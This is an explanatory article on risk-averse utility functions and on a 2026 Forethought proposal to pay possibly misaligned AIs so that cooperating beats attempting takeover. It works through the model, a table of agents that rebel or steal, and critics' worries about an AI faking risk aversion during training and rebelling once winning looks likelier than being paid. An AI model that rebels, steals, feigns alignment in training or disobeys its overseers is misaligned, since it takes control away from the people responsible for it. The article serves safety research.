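The first agent would give up a sure 99 for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000, but if the sure amount rises to 100, it refuses a 99.9% chance of 1,000. With one extra unit, it goes from being the most reckless of the three to being as cautious as any agent, while the other two hardly change their behaviour.

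The first agent is so reckless at 99 partly because it has nothing else to bet on. If it could make fair bets, it would choose as the second agent does, but most choices an artificial agent faces do not come with a market in fair bets.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

The same comparison between a safe payment and a gamble appears in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought for limiting the damage if an AI turns out to have goals its developers did not intend. An AI that only wants to make paperclips might try to seize control of the world because it has nothing to lose. Forethought suggests paying AIs for their work, letting them spend the money with some vetting, and training them to be risk-averse about money and computing power, so that small payments are enough to discourage such attempts.

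Without risk aversion, the price would be absurd. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally, and thought it had a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would want more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought would rather have AIs that prefer a sure $40 to a 50% chance of $100. Its model for such an AI has the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the value today of future payments, and α measures its risk aversion. Forethought mostly uses α = 0.01. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, and no amount of money brings the total above 1.

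Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and leaves the AI with nothing if it fails. Developers offer x dollars for cooperation, and the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires about $394. If the AI discounts future money by 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. The prize for rebellion makes no difference to this calculation once it is large, because its utility can't exceed 1.

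As Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe, we can read this utility function as the probability that w meets an unknown target, where the target follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $100. An agent that has not yet reached such a target always needs another $100 on average, however much it already has. Correspondingly, the AI's attitude to a gamble does not depend on its wealth, which is why Forethought chose the function. The AI therefore doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can tell whether it chose correctly without knowing how rich it thinks it is.

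Spreading out the target also removes the jump at 100. When choosing between a sure amount and a gamble that pays 1,000 with probability p, this AI gambles if p is above 0.628 when the sure amount is 99, and above 0.632 when it is 100.

An AI with a fixed target would be harder to deal with. The table shows how different AIs would respond to an offer of $394 that they think developers have a 51% chance of honouring. In one case, the alternative is a rebellion with a 50% chance of success. In the other, it is a theft of $10 with a 99% chance of success.

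| AI's preferences | Offer or rebellion | Offer or theft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of $10 | Cooperates | Steals |
| Fixed target of $100 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Fixed target of $1,000 | Rebels | Indifferent |
| Forethought's utility function, α = 0.01 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Values every dollar equally | Rebels | Cooperates |

If the target is $1,000, the offer is worth nothing to the AI, which would rebel even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. An offer of $1,000 on the same terms would make it cooperate. An agent with a threshold therefore avoids risk when a safe option reaches the threshold, but otherwise takes even very long odds. Developers relying on a fixed target would need to know it precisely, because offering a few dollars too little could make the AI rebel. With Forethought's function, even an AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would cooperate for about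 $3.94 million.

A very low target also causes trouble. An AI that needs only $10 will choose the method most likely to get it, even if that means stealing. Forethought gives this example as a reason not to make AIs too risk-averse.

### Training and its critics

Training on pass/fail tasks can't produce this kind of risk aversion by itself. Forethought proposes paying an AI during ordinary training, with each payment calculated so that a higher expected reward also means a higher expected utility of money. But a task with only two possible rewards has only two possible payments, so every AI that prefers the larger payment maximises its chance of getting it, whatever its attitude to risk. To address this, Forethought suggests adding penalties for long answers, letting the AI bet on its own success, and using tasks with more than two grades of result.

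Unlike a pass/fail score, the utility function also has no lower limit, so it can penalise disasters far more heavily. Forethought imagines an AI that likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. With α = 0.01, it would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A similar AI that cared only about human welfare might disobey any instruction that slightly increased the risk of catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against giving this kind of risk aversion to an AI whose only aim is to maximise welfare.

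Critics doubt that an AI trained on small gambles would stay cautious when it had a real chance to take over, especially if it had only pretended to be risk-averse during training. Forethought accepts that this could happen. Nobody can safely test an AI on a real opportunity to take over, but in Forethought's early experiments on language models, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

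Another criticism is that payments only postpone a rebellion. Once an AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid, no offer is large enough to stop it from rebelling. Forethought agrees, and hopes developers could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their goals and help make later ones safe.

Some critics would prefer AIs that take more risks, because a failed takeover attempt would alert people to the danger more effectively than a confession bought for a few hundred dollars. Defenders of the proposal reply that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some chance of succeeding.
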